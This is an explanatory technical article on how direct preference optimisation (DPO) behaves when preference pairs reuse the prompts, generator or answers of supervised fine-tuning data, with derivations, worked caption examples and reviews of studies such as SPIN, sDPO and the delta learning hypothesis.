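# Overfitting in preference-based fine-tuning when preference data and supervised data share a source

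## What does it mean for preference data and supervised data to share a source?

Preference-based fine-tuning is a late stage in training language models and vision-language models (which take images as well as text and answer in text). Developers start with a model that has already learned general language from a very large body of writing. They first train it to reproduce example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train it on comparisons, each made up of two answers to the same prompt with the better one marked. A widely used method for learning from such comparisons is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning.

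Beyond some amount, adding preference comparisons may stop improving the model or even make it worse, and people tend to call either result overfitting. One possible cause is that the comparisons share a source with the supervised data. If both use the same prompts or images, or the same model wrote both, the model may learn little from the extra comparisons. Testing this explanation requires knowing what the two datasets share and how the model has gone wrong. Both can vary, and an explanation that fits one combination may not fit another.

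### From imitation to comparison

Suppose a company wants a model that describes photographs. It collects 40,000 photographs and has a stronger model write a caption for each. During SFT the captioner receives a photograph with an instruction, and training raises the probability that it would produce the caption supplied. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the probability of a whole caption is the product of these. The quantity that SFT tries to make small, its loss, is

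$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt (the photograph plus the instruction), $y$ is the example caption, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives $y$. All logarithms are natural. The loss weights every token of the example caption equally. If the caption mentions a dog that is not in the photograph, SFT still trains the model to mention it. The loss also does not mark any of the captioner's other possible captions as wrong.

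A preference pair provides that missing information. It consists of two captions of one photograph, the chosen $y_w$ and the rejected $y_l$ (for "win" and "lose"). The judge may be a person, another model or a fixed rule. According to Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025) in *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, SFT teaches a model to carry out instructions, while comparisons are most useful where several answers would be valid and some are better than others.

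DPO needs two copies of the model. The policy is the copy in training. The reference model is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood at the end of SFT. Each pair has a margin, $m$: how much more the policy favours the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. With $\pi_\theta$ for the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference model,

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

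and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the preference dataset, $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer picks, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss on a single pair is just $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$.

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. In the older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model that scores answers, then train the policy to earn high scores while paying a penalty, scaled by $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model. For any reward $r$, the best policy under that bargain has a known form:

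$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer, so it can't be computed in practice. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. They then used the Bradley-Terry model, in which a judge prefers $y_w$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. Both answers have the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels in the subtraction. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy makes the reward difference $\beta m$, which depends only on probabilities that the two models can compute. DPO then chooses the policy that makes the judge's recorded choices most likely.

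Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, which for DPO is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ means the direction in parameter space in which a quantity grows fastest. So each pair pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the pair's weight, $\sigma(-\beta m)$, sets the strength of that push.

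Take one pair of captions and set $\beta = 0.1$. Before the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so the margin is zero whatever the captions contain. The loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and the weight is 0.5. Every pair in the dataset starts there. Say the reference model gives the chosen caption a log-probability of −60 and the rejected caption −58, a slight lean towards the worse one. After some training the policy gives them −55 and −83. The chosen caption has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 25, so the margin is 30 and $\beta m$ is 3. The loss has dropped to 0.049 and the weight to about 0.05, a tenth of what it was. This pair has nearly finished its work. (A margin of 30 multiplies the odds between the captions by about ten trillion, which sounds absurd, but over two captions of 75 tokens each it comes to a shift of 0.2 per token.)

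Suppose the policy had instead ended at −70 and −98. The good caption would be less likely than it was at the start, but the loss and the weight would be the same as before, because DPO's loss depends only on the margin, which would again be 30.

### Three ways for the datasets to overlap

The simplest overlap is in the prompts. The company reuses its 40,000 photographs, obtains two new captions for each, and asks a judge to choose. This is common. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's technical report on a family of open language models, about 85% of the Instruct model's roughly 260,000 preference prompts come from datasets that also supplied its SFT prompts.

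There is little direct evidence that reuse does harm. For an earlier model from the same institute, *Tulu 3* (2024) reported slightly better results from prompts not used in SFT than from reused ones, and the best results from a mixture of the two. Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on a very small scale, with GPT-2 continuing Shakespeare's sonnets. Pairs built from the sonnets used in SFT raised a text-similarity score by 0.19 points over SFT alone, and pairs from unseen sonnets raised it by 0.28. However, repeated runs of one SFT model with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.28, so the comparison is inconclusive. The amount of SFT data also differed, because holding back half the sonnets for DPO left only half for SFT. In addition, the DPO loss that Feng and Yang print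 omits the reference model.

The two datasets can also share a generator. The model that wrote the SFT captions also writes the chosen captions, perhaps with a weaker model supplying the rejected ones. Even if all the photographs are new, the chosen captions keep the style of the SFT captions, such as their typical length, their vocabulary or a habit of naming the foreground first. The policy has already learned to imitate that style, so the chosen captions are more predictable to it.

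The original DPO experiments include an extreme case of this overlap. Rafailov and colleagues had no SFT model for a dialogue task, so they made one by running SFT on the chosen answers, then ran DPO on pairs containing those same answers. The supervised and preference data therefore shared prompts, generator and answers. They did this so that the reference model might plausibly produce the answers in the pairs. GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred the resulting 2.8-billion-parameter policy's answers to the dataset's chosen answers. DPO helped in this case despite complete overlap on the chosen side, but a single experiment from 2023 is little evidence of how long the benefit lasts as the data grow.

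In the remaining arrangement, the company has the captioner write several captions for each new photograph after SFT, and a judge picks the best and the worst. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Tencent's Hunyuan team did this with a real captioner. GPT-4o wrote the SFT captions, and the trained captioner wrote both sides of the preference pairs. The link to the SFT data is indirect here, since the captioner learned to write from those captions and its samples inherit their habits and probably some of their mistakes.

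Pairs of this kind are on-policy data, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained. Off-policy data come from other models or from people. Papers differ on where the boundary lies. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines on-policy answers as ones generated during the training loop, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also includes answers from a recent checkpoint and describes a common compromise, in which developers generate one batch before training begins. The pairs in such a batch are fully on-policy only at the first step, because training then changes the policy but not the pairs. For this reason, the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) classes standard preference optimisation as off-policy, even though the model itself may have generated the data.

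### Why developers sample from their own model

The general DPO recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, samples responses from the SFT model. The rejected captions are then mistakes that the policy actually makes. Penalizing a caption that the policy would never write changes almost nothing about what it does write. The recipe is also easy to repeat. *OffSeeker* (2026), a project on research agents (models that carry out long searches for information), ran its SFT model several times on each task, took the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring attempts, and paired them in every combination. This produced about 21,000 pairs without using another model to write any of them.

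The results mostly favour training a model on its own answers. *CroCo* (2026), which presents a method for multilingual preference training, reports gains in 10 of 14 settings when EuroLLM-9B trained on its own answers. When the same pipeline used answers from a smaller model, aya-3B, scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often stayed flat or fell slightly. At least for these two models, the source of the answers explains this better than their quality does, because aya-3B improved in 11 of 14 settings when it trained on its own answers.

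Sun and colleagues found more mixed results. They took the prompts from one public dataset, used one judge to label all the pairs, and varied only the source of the answers. The figures below are win rates in percent, corrected for length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a judge model to compare answers with fixed reference answers.

| Model | Before DPO | After off-policy pairs | After on-policy pairs |
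|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from on-policy pairs as from off-policy pairs. Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy pairs as from off-policy ones, and Phi-2 got worse when trained on its own answers. But after one round of off-policy training, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from on-policy pairs and only 3 from more off-policy pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs varied answers from other sources until its own samples are good enough to learn from. Phi-2's samples were presumably never good enough.

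A shared source is not a defect in itself, since the model's own outputs are the most closely related data of all and are often the best available. If sharing does cause problems, the cause must be something more specific, such as a pair that repeats what SFT has already taught or a quirk that appears in every pair from one generator.

### What people mean by overfitting

In textbook overfitting, a model's loss on its training examples keeps falling while its loss on unseen examples of the same kind stays high or rises. Feng and Yang observed this when they trained GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. With 2,830 training examples and 40 passes over them, the training loss ended at 0.033 and the loss on unseen examples at 0.770. With 283,000 examples and eight passes, the losses were 0.200 and 0.280, so more data reduced the overfitting. With preference data, by contrast,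 the reported problem appears as data are added, and "overfitting" refers to at least three different results.

The mildest outcome is a plateau, where further pairs bring no measurable gain. Zhang and colleagues saw one in their captioner, where the share of captions without invented details rose quickly and then levelled off. A plateau wastes computing time and labels but does not make the model worse. Its cause is hard to infer from the plateau alone, because the pairs may be redundant, the model may be close to the test's maximum score, or training may have slowed for some other reason.

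A decline on held-out tasks is more serious. The developers of Olmo 3 trained on preference sets of increasing size and found that scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until somewhere between 75,000 and 100,000 pairs. Beyond that, more pairs either left scores unchanged or lowered them. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had not yet levelled off when the other two began to drop, so whether a training run counts as overfitted or unfinished can depend on the test. Repeating old pairs can also cause a decline. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that the win rate of DPO models against their starting point rose during the first few passes over the data and then fell sharply. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues had noticed a slight dip late in training and asked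 whether it was an early sign of such a decline.

The third result is the easiest to miss, because the training curves look healthy. The margin keeps growing while the answers do not improve. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, kept the prompts fixed and compared two ways of making the pairs. When many models wrote the answers and a judge ranked them, a one-billion-parameter model gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks. When one larger model always wrote the chosen answer and one smaller model always wrote the rejected answer, the average changed by −0.14. Yet across the models they trained, the policies found the single-pair data much easier to sort: the share of pairs with a positive margin differed by about 27% in its favour. (Curci and colleagues multiply $\beta$ into the margin and divide by answer length, so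 the size of their margins is not comparable with the 30 in the example above.)

A validation set does not necessarily expose the problem. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on a public collection of conversations with human preference labels. The policy kept getting better at telling chosen from rejected answers in pairs it had never seen, but the win rate of its own answers against the reference model's peaked and then fell. By the standard definition this policy was not overfitting, since it generalised well to new pairs. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls such cases overoptimisation, which comes from pushing a training signal past the point where it still tracks quality, and distinguishes them from overfitting, which comes from training data too narrow for the eventual test.

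The second half of the worked example shows one way a margin can mislead. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026), a study of agents that operate software for customers, tested 16 DPO configurations and got very uneven results. One drove the score on banking tasks down to 0.01, and another made the agent forget how to handle airline and retail requests. A simple check of whether the policy still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the reference model did was a better guide to which version to keep than the margin or the accuracy on pairs.

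### More pairs also mean more steps

Most DPO runs pass over the data once or a few times. In a single pass, the number of updates is the number of pairs divided by the batch size (the number of pairs used per update). With a batch size of 64, 20,000 pairs give about 310 updates and 200,000 give about 3,100. The model trained on the larger set sees ten times as many pairs and also gets ten times as many updates, each of which can move it further from the reference model and from whatever model wrote the pairs. A graph of quality against dataset size therefore combines the effects of more data and more updates.

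Separating the effects of data variety and the amount of training takes extra runs. One run could make ten passes over the 20,000 pairs and another a single pass over 200,000, so that the number of steps matches and only the variety of the data differs. Another option is to keep the pairs fixed and change the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Intermediate checkpoints from one long run are a weaker substitute, because many training schedules shrink the learning rate gradually towards the planned end. Under such a schedule, a model halfway through a long run has been trained differently from one that finished a run half as long.

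The Olmo 3 developers trained for one pass and tried several learning rates and dataset sizes "to control the amount of total optimization", so using a smaller dataset was in effect a way of stopping early. Performance peaked at 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, which is good evidence about when to stop training with that recipe for those two tests. It does not establish that the later pairs were redundant or worse than the earlier ones.

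## What can a preference pair still teach a model that has already learned the chosen answer?

A preference pair is redundant if training on it no longer improves the policy. The DPO gradient gives exact conditions for this at the first step of training, which depend on where each answer came from and whether a judge ranked the two answers.

### When the pushes cancel

Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so for a given prompt the gradient at the first step reduces to

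$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_l}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

where $\pi_w$ is the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ the distribution of rejected ones. If one model writes both answers and a coin toss decides which to mark as chosen, the two distributions are the same and the terms cancel.

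Suppose a photograph has only two possible captions: A, which is accurate, and B, which invents a dog. The policy writes A with probability $p$, and training changes $p$ through a single number $s$, with $p = \sigma(s)$. The slope of $\log p$ in $s$ is $1-p$, and the slope of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. A pair that favours A over B therefore pushes $s$ up by $(1-p)+p = 1$ unit, before the factor $\beta/2$. The opposite pair pushes it down by one unit, and a pair with the same caption twice does nothing. If A makes up a share $q_w$ of the chosen captions and a share $q_l$ of the rejected ones, the average push is

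$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,(q_w - q_l)$$

The policy's own probability has dropped out, so what the policy already knows matters only if the policy wrote some of the captions.

Suppose a teacher writes caption A 90% of the time and caption B otherwise, while the policy writes A 70% of the time and B otherwise. If the teacher supplies the chosen captions and the policy supplies the rejected ones, about 27 of every 100 pairs favour A, 7 favour B, and 66 contain the same caption twice. The gap between the shares favouring A and B is 0.2. Once the policy also writes A 90% of the time, about 9 pairs favour A and 9 favour B, so the gap is zero.

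Suppose the policy, still at 90%, writes both captions, and a judge marks the accurate one as chosen whenever they differ. They differ in 18 pairs out of 100, and A is chosen in all 18, so the gap is 0.18, almost as large as the gap the teacher provided when the policy was at 70%. If the judge is right only three times in four, the gap falls to 0.09, and if the judge guesses, it falls to zero. The judge's signal also weakens as the policy improves, because at 99% only about two pairs in 100 contain different captions. But it still favours A after the policy has become more accurate than the teacher, whereas unsorted teacher captions would then make the policy less accurate.

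The pairs still affect the policy even when their expected effect is zero. Each of the 18 mixed pairs in the unsorted case contributes to the gradient with full weight, and in a finite dataset these contributions never cancel exactly. A large model can also overfit by memorising which answer in each pair is marked as chosen, which lowers its training loss.

The same algebra applies to real answers, which have far more than two possible values. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples is always zero, because the probabilities must sum to one. So if the rejected answers come from the policy, their term averages to zero, leaving only the chosen term, which is the SFT gradient multiplied by $\beta/2$. On average, the first step therefore moves the policy in the same direction as another step of SFT on the chosen answers.

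*What Matters in Data for DPO?* extends this to a whole run in which the policy keeps generating new rejected answers. For small $\beta$, the run approximates SFT plus a mild penalty for moving away from the reference model. An experiment with Tülu-3-8B-SFT supports the approximation. On AlpacaEval, the starting model scored 12.7, DPO with fresh rejected answers reached 37.6, and SFT on the same chosen answers reached 35.8. On a second dataset, DPO scored 19.0 and SFT scored 18.7. The model had something to learn from either method, since the prompts were new to it and the chosen answers were the best of five.

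Familiarity also changes how much each half of a pair contributes to the update. In the caption example, a policy at 70% gets 0.3 of its unit push from the chosen side and 0.7 from the rejected side. At 99% the split is 0.01 to 0.99, so the model learns almost only what to avoid. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, reach a related result by treating the two probabilities as coordinates: DPO lowers the rejected answer's probability faster than it raises the chosen one's. They also conclude that updates are small where both probabilities are high. This conclusion is harder to apply because two different answers to one prompt cannot both have a probability near one.

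### Training against the model's own answers

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a training method that builds preference pairs without a judge. The chosen answer comes from the SFT dataset, and the rejected answer is what the current model writes for the same prompt. The loss has the same form as DPO's. After each round, the new model becomes the reference model and writes a new set of rejected answers.

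One experiment started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had made one pass over UltraChat200k, a set of conversations generated with OpenAI's models. It reused 50,000 of those prompts and their answers as the chosen side of the preference pairs, so the model had already trained on every chosen answer. The first round of preference training still raised the average over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 60.80, and four rounds raised it to 63.16. Giving the starting model another pass of ordinary supervised fine-tuning instead lowered the average to 57.23.

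A model can train on an answer without learning it. When asked how people in Southampton commute, the SFT model made up exact percentages, even though the answer in its training set began with a disclaimer about having no current data. After one round of SPIN, the model gave the same disclaimer and left out the percentages.

It is less clear why SPIN beat SFT. If the first step is the same on average, the advantage must come from later steps or from the settings of the two runs. One possible cause is that DPO gives a pair less weight once the policy has separated its answers, while SFT has no such weighting. But the SFT run also used the full dataset of 200,000 conversations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

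Chen and colleagues prove that once the policy's answers follow the same distribution as the SFT answers, no change to the policy can lower SPIN's loss. Until then, there is some value of $\beta$ for which a change would lower it. The researchers accept that the SFT data therefore sets a ceiling on the method. Two analyses from 2026 agree. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* classes SPIN as a form of imitation whose target limits what the model can gain, and *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes SPIN's goal as recovering a policy at the level of the demonstrations.

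The theorem does not promise a smooth approach to the ceiling. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, one round would produce

$$\pi_{\mathrm{new}}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the caption example, with the policy at 70% and the teacher at 90%, a $\beta$ of 1 takes the policy to 90%, while a $\beta$ of 5 takes it only to 75%. At the common setting of 0.1, the exponent is 10, and the policy would write A about 1.7 million times for every B, far beyond the teacher. Real runs presumably stop well short of this. Still, a single round of SPIN can overshoot the teacher's distribution, even though that distribution is its fixed point.

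SPIN's gains shrank with each round, from 2.66 points to 1.32, 0.85 and then 0.19, as if approaching a ceiling. Chen and colleagues read them that way, but they also changed the settings as they went. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) later reran SPIN for five rounds on different benchmarks.

| Round | Average of six benchmarks, Chen and colleagues | Peak learning rate | $\beta$ | Average of ten benchmarks, Wang and colleagues |
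|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | – | – | 38.56 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 40.07 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 39.84 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 41.14 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 | 40.92 |
| 5 | – | – | – | 40.62 |

The learning rates and values of $\beta$ are from the original runs. A learning rate five times smaller would shrink the gains of the last two rounds however much useful signal remained in the data. The change to $\beta$ matters even more. At 0.1, a pair's weight falls to about 0.05 when its margin reaches 30. At 5.0, it falls that far at a margin of only 0.6, so the policy could hardly change in the fourth round. The gain of 0.19 is therefore poor evidence that the data had no useful signal left.

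In the rerun, the average peaked in the third round and then slipped. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had reported the same pattern, but the two papers share a lead author and a laboratory, so they are not independent checks. Both attribute the decline to a vanishing training signal. They argue that once the model's answer is identical to the dataset's, the margin is zero whatever the policy does, so every policy has the same loss.

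That argument holds only if the two texts match word for word, which long answers seldom do. If only the distributions match, the loss is not flat, and by the theorem of Chen and colleagues it is lowest at the current policy. Noise seems a likelier cause. Every round starts with a new reference model, which resets all margins to zero and gives every pair its full weight again, regardless of how consistently the pairs move the model in one direction. The individual scores also suggest that the model had not stopped learning. Between the third and fifth rounds of the rerun, accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 14.5 to 22.9, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 57.7 to 53.6. The policy was still changing, but the average score obscures this because it combines a gain in one skill with a loss in another.

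Judged pairs still helped after SPIN had levelled off. Chen and colleagues took the model from the fourth round and ran DPO on 62,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 had rated answers from many models. The average score rose by another 0.89 points to 64.05. This is consistent with the idea that a judge gives the model something to learn from again, but the prompts and answers were also new, so the whole gain can't be attributed to the judge.

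### Direct measurements of overlap

SPIN reuses SFT answers by design. Few studies have examined a model after it has trained on a given set of pairs, or compared familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones.

In *sDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) split their preference data into two parts and ran DPO on one after the other, using the model from the first step as the reference model for the second. To compare reference models, they computed the mean of $\log \pi(y_w\mid x) - \log \pi(y_l\mid x)$ over the pairs in UltraFeedback. The mean was −38.60 for the SFT model, which therefore favoured the rejected answers on average. It was −25.10 after DPO on a different dataset and 84.35 after DPO on UltraFeedback itself. Kim and colleagues call this last value a likely sign of overfitting.

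The jump of 109 is large. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, a pair with that margin has a weight of about 0.00002, so another pass against the old reference model would teach the policy almost nothing. But DPO is designed to raise this margin. Telling whether the model memorised these pairs or learned a general preference would require the same measurement on UltraFeedback pairs left out of training, which Kim and colleagues do not report. The overlap here is also between successive rounds of preference training rather than between preference data and SFT data.

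Their practical warning still holds. If a developer uses such a model as both policy and reference model and trains on UltraFeedback again, every margin starts from zero, and the loss treats 60,000 familiar pairs as if they were new. Refreshing the reference model also did little for quality by itself. Ordinary DPO on all the data averaged 72.67 on four benchmarks. The two-step run averaged 74.31 when it trained on easier pairs first, but 72.56 when the data was divided at random.

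Feng and Yang's sonnet experiment addresses the question of shared prompts more closely. One version used 97 pairs from familiar sonnets, and the other used 65 pairs from unseen ones. In both, Shakespeare's own lines were the chosen answer and GPT-2's attempt was the rejected one. The gains were 0.19 and 0.28 points respectively, a difference of only 0.09.

That difference depends on four measured scores (two models before DPO and two after). If each score came from a single round of sampling, with a standard deviation of 0.28, the difference would have a standard deviation of about 0.56. If each was an average over 20 rounds, it would be about 0.13. Neither estimate includes variation between training runs. The scores also come from a development set of only 12 sonnets, which Feng and Yang used to pick the best pass of each run. The version with familiar sonnets even finished with the higher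 score, 41.94 against 41.74, because it started from a better SFT model.

Their other task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, is more informative about overlap, although they did not design it for that purpose. SFT trained the model to give the correct label. DPO then used the same questions, with the correct label as the chosen answer and the wrong label as the rejected one. With only two labels, knowing which is right also tells you which is wrong, so the preference pairs contained no information that the SFT data lacked. DPO raised accuracy from 89.87% to 90.05%, or about 73 more correct decisions out of 40,430. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, SFT reached only 87.70%, and DPO raised that to 88.48%. These are single runs, but they fit the derivation, in which DPO can add only a little when the data overlap completely, and adds more when SFT has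 learned the task less well.

### The quality of the chosen answer, or the gap between the two

If familiar answers limit what DPO can teach, a developer could look for better chosen answers or more instructive rejected ones. Two groups tested these options in 2025, both mainly on Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* presents evidence that the quality of the chosen answer matters more than that of the rejected one. For each prompt, a reward model ranked five answers from best to worst. With the worst answer always rejected, better chosen answers raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 26.7, 30.9 and 36.5. With the best answer always chosen, changing the rejected answer moved the score only between 33.6 and 36.5. Better chosen answers also widen the quality gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so the first comparison mixes two effects.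 A further experiment separated them. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant, while a wider gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen answers were held fixed.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison et al., 2025) argues that a model can learn from the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Its simplest test uses a trait with no value in itself, the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4. DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen answer and two in the rejected one raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1. Pairs with three headings on both sides, the zero-gap case in the derivation, left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

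This result also weakens a theoretical argument for the other view. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a theorem that DPO cannot raise the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs. That holds if each answer has its own adjustable probability. In a neural network all answers share parameters, and the Llama model learned "more headings" as a direction which it then followed far beyond any answer in its data. (Eighty-one headings is hardly an improvement, of course. The gap supplied a direction and nothing told the model where to stop.)

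Geng and colleagues also tested DPO with chosen answers that the model had written itself. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 50,000 prompts, and its answers were paired with rejected answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, a small gain, and one of the eight scores fell by 1.3 points. SFT on the same chosen answers lowered the average to 62.7, and DPO on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. Of the three runs, only the one trained to prefer the stronger model's answers over the weaker model's improved on the starting model.

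The effect was much larger with Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Its original preference data relied on much stronger models and on GPT-4o as judge. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with pairs in which a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answer and a 1.5-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answer. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, against 63.0 with the original data. Some of the gain may be ordinary learning from answers better than Tülu's own, because the larger Qwen model matched Tülu on average but scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, where Tülu had 31.2. The Llama pairs are cleaner evidence, because they raised accuracy on grade-school math problems from 76.0 to 81.5 although the Llama model that wrote the chosen answers scored only 75.7.

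The two sets of findings conflict less than they appear to. Geng and colleagues used 21 datasets built from Qwen models of different sizes and found that gains grew with the quality gap between chosen and rejected answers until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then levelled off. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* measures gaps on a different scale, so all its pairs may already have been past that point, where widening the gap would do little. The disagreement about chosen answers is harder to reconcile. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from improving them beyond the policy's own level, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports large benefits, mostly on AlpacaEval, which rewards answers that a judge model prefers. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, the same improvement in chosen answers raised scores by only 0.7 to 2.8 points.

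The two views recommend different things when SFT has already taught the model the chosen answers. If the quality of the chosen answer limits how good the model can get, the captioning company should pay for better captions than the ones it used for SFT. If the model instead learns from the difference in quality between the chosen and rejected answers, the company can keep those captions and look for worse ones to use as the rejected answers.

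A theorem by Geng and colleagues suggests that the second option needs some care. They treat the student and the two teachers as directions in a space with many dimensions, where a model is more accurate the smaller its angle to the true direction. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of that angle for the student, the teacher behind the chosen answers and the teacher behind the rejected ones. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be their errors, meaning the part of each direction (scaled to length one) that points away from the truth. With enough dimensions and a suitable length of training, the student very probably improves if

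$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal. It shrinks as the student improves, because the factor $1-\alpha_0^2$ falls from 0.51 when $\alpha_0$ is 0.7 to 0.19 when $\alpha_0$ is 0.9. The right side measures how far the teachers' errors reinforce the student's own. Geng and colleagues point out that unrelated errors are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so the right side is usually close to zero.

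A student that learned from the chosen teacher during SFT makes errors closely related to that teacher's. In the extreme case, the student is a copy of the chosen teacher, with both at 0.9 and the rejected teacher at 0.7. If the rejected teacher's errors are unrelated to the student's, the left side is 0.04 and the right side is 0.17, so the condition fails. If the rejected teacher makes the same kind of errors as the student, only larger, the right side becomes −0.11 and the condition holds. In this simple model, chosen answers the student has already learned remain useful when the rejected answers contain larger versions of the student's own errors. This may explain why a smaller model from the same family worked as the source of rejected answers for Llama, although a single experiment with a gain of 0.4 points is not enough to confirm it.

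The failed single-pair run by Curci and colleagues showed that a gap in quality is not enough by itself. Geng and colleagues also found an exception when they paired answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. The chosen answers were better than the rejected ones, and both were far above Tülu's level, but training on these pairs made Tülu worse, and the probabilities of both fell.

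## Why can DPO make a model worse after the useful signal is used up?

Redundant pairs can do harm because DPO keeps updating the policy even after it ranks every chosen answer above its rejected partner. The loss keeps falling as the margin between the two answers grows, so training continues to widen margins that are already wide enough. The policy can widen them while making good answers less likely and making answers that no judge has seen more likely.

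### A minimum at infinity

Suppose 80% of people prefer caption A to caption B, and a dataset contains a great many of their verdicts on this one pair. With $m$ as the margin of A over B, the average DPO loss is

$$-0.8\log\sigma(\beta m) - 0.2\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta m) = 0.8$, so $\beta m$ is about 1.39. The best margin $m$ is therefore 13.9 if $\beta$ is 0.1 and 1.39 if $\beta$ is 1. Here $\beta$ works as intended, because a larger value keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

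If the dataset contains a single comparison, in which A was preferred to B, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the margin $m$ grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The optimal policy gives B a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

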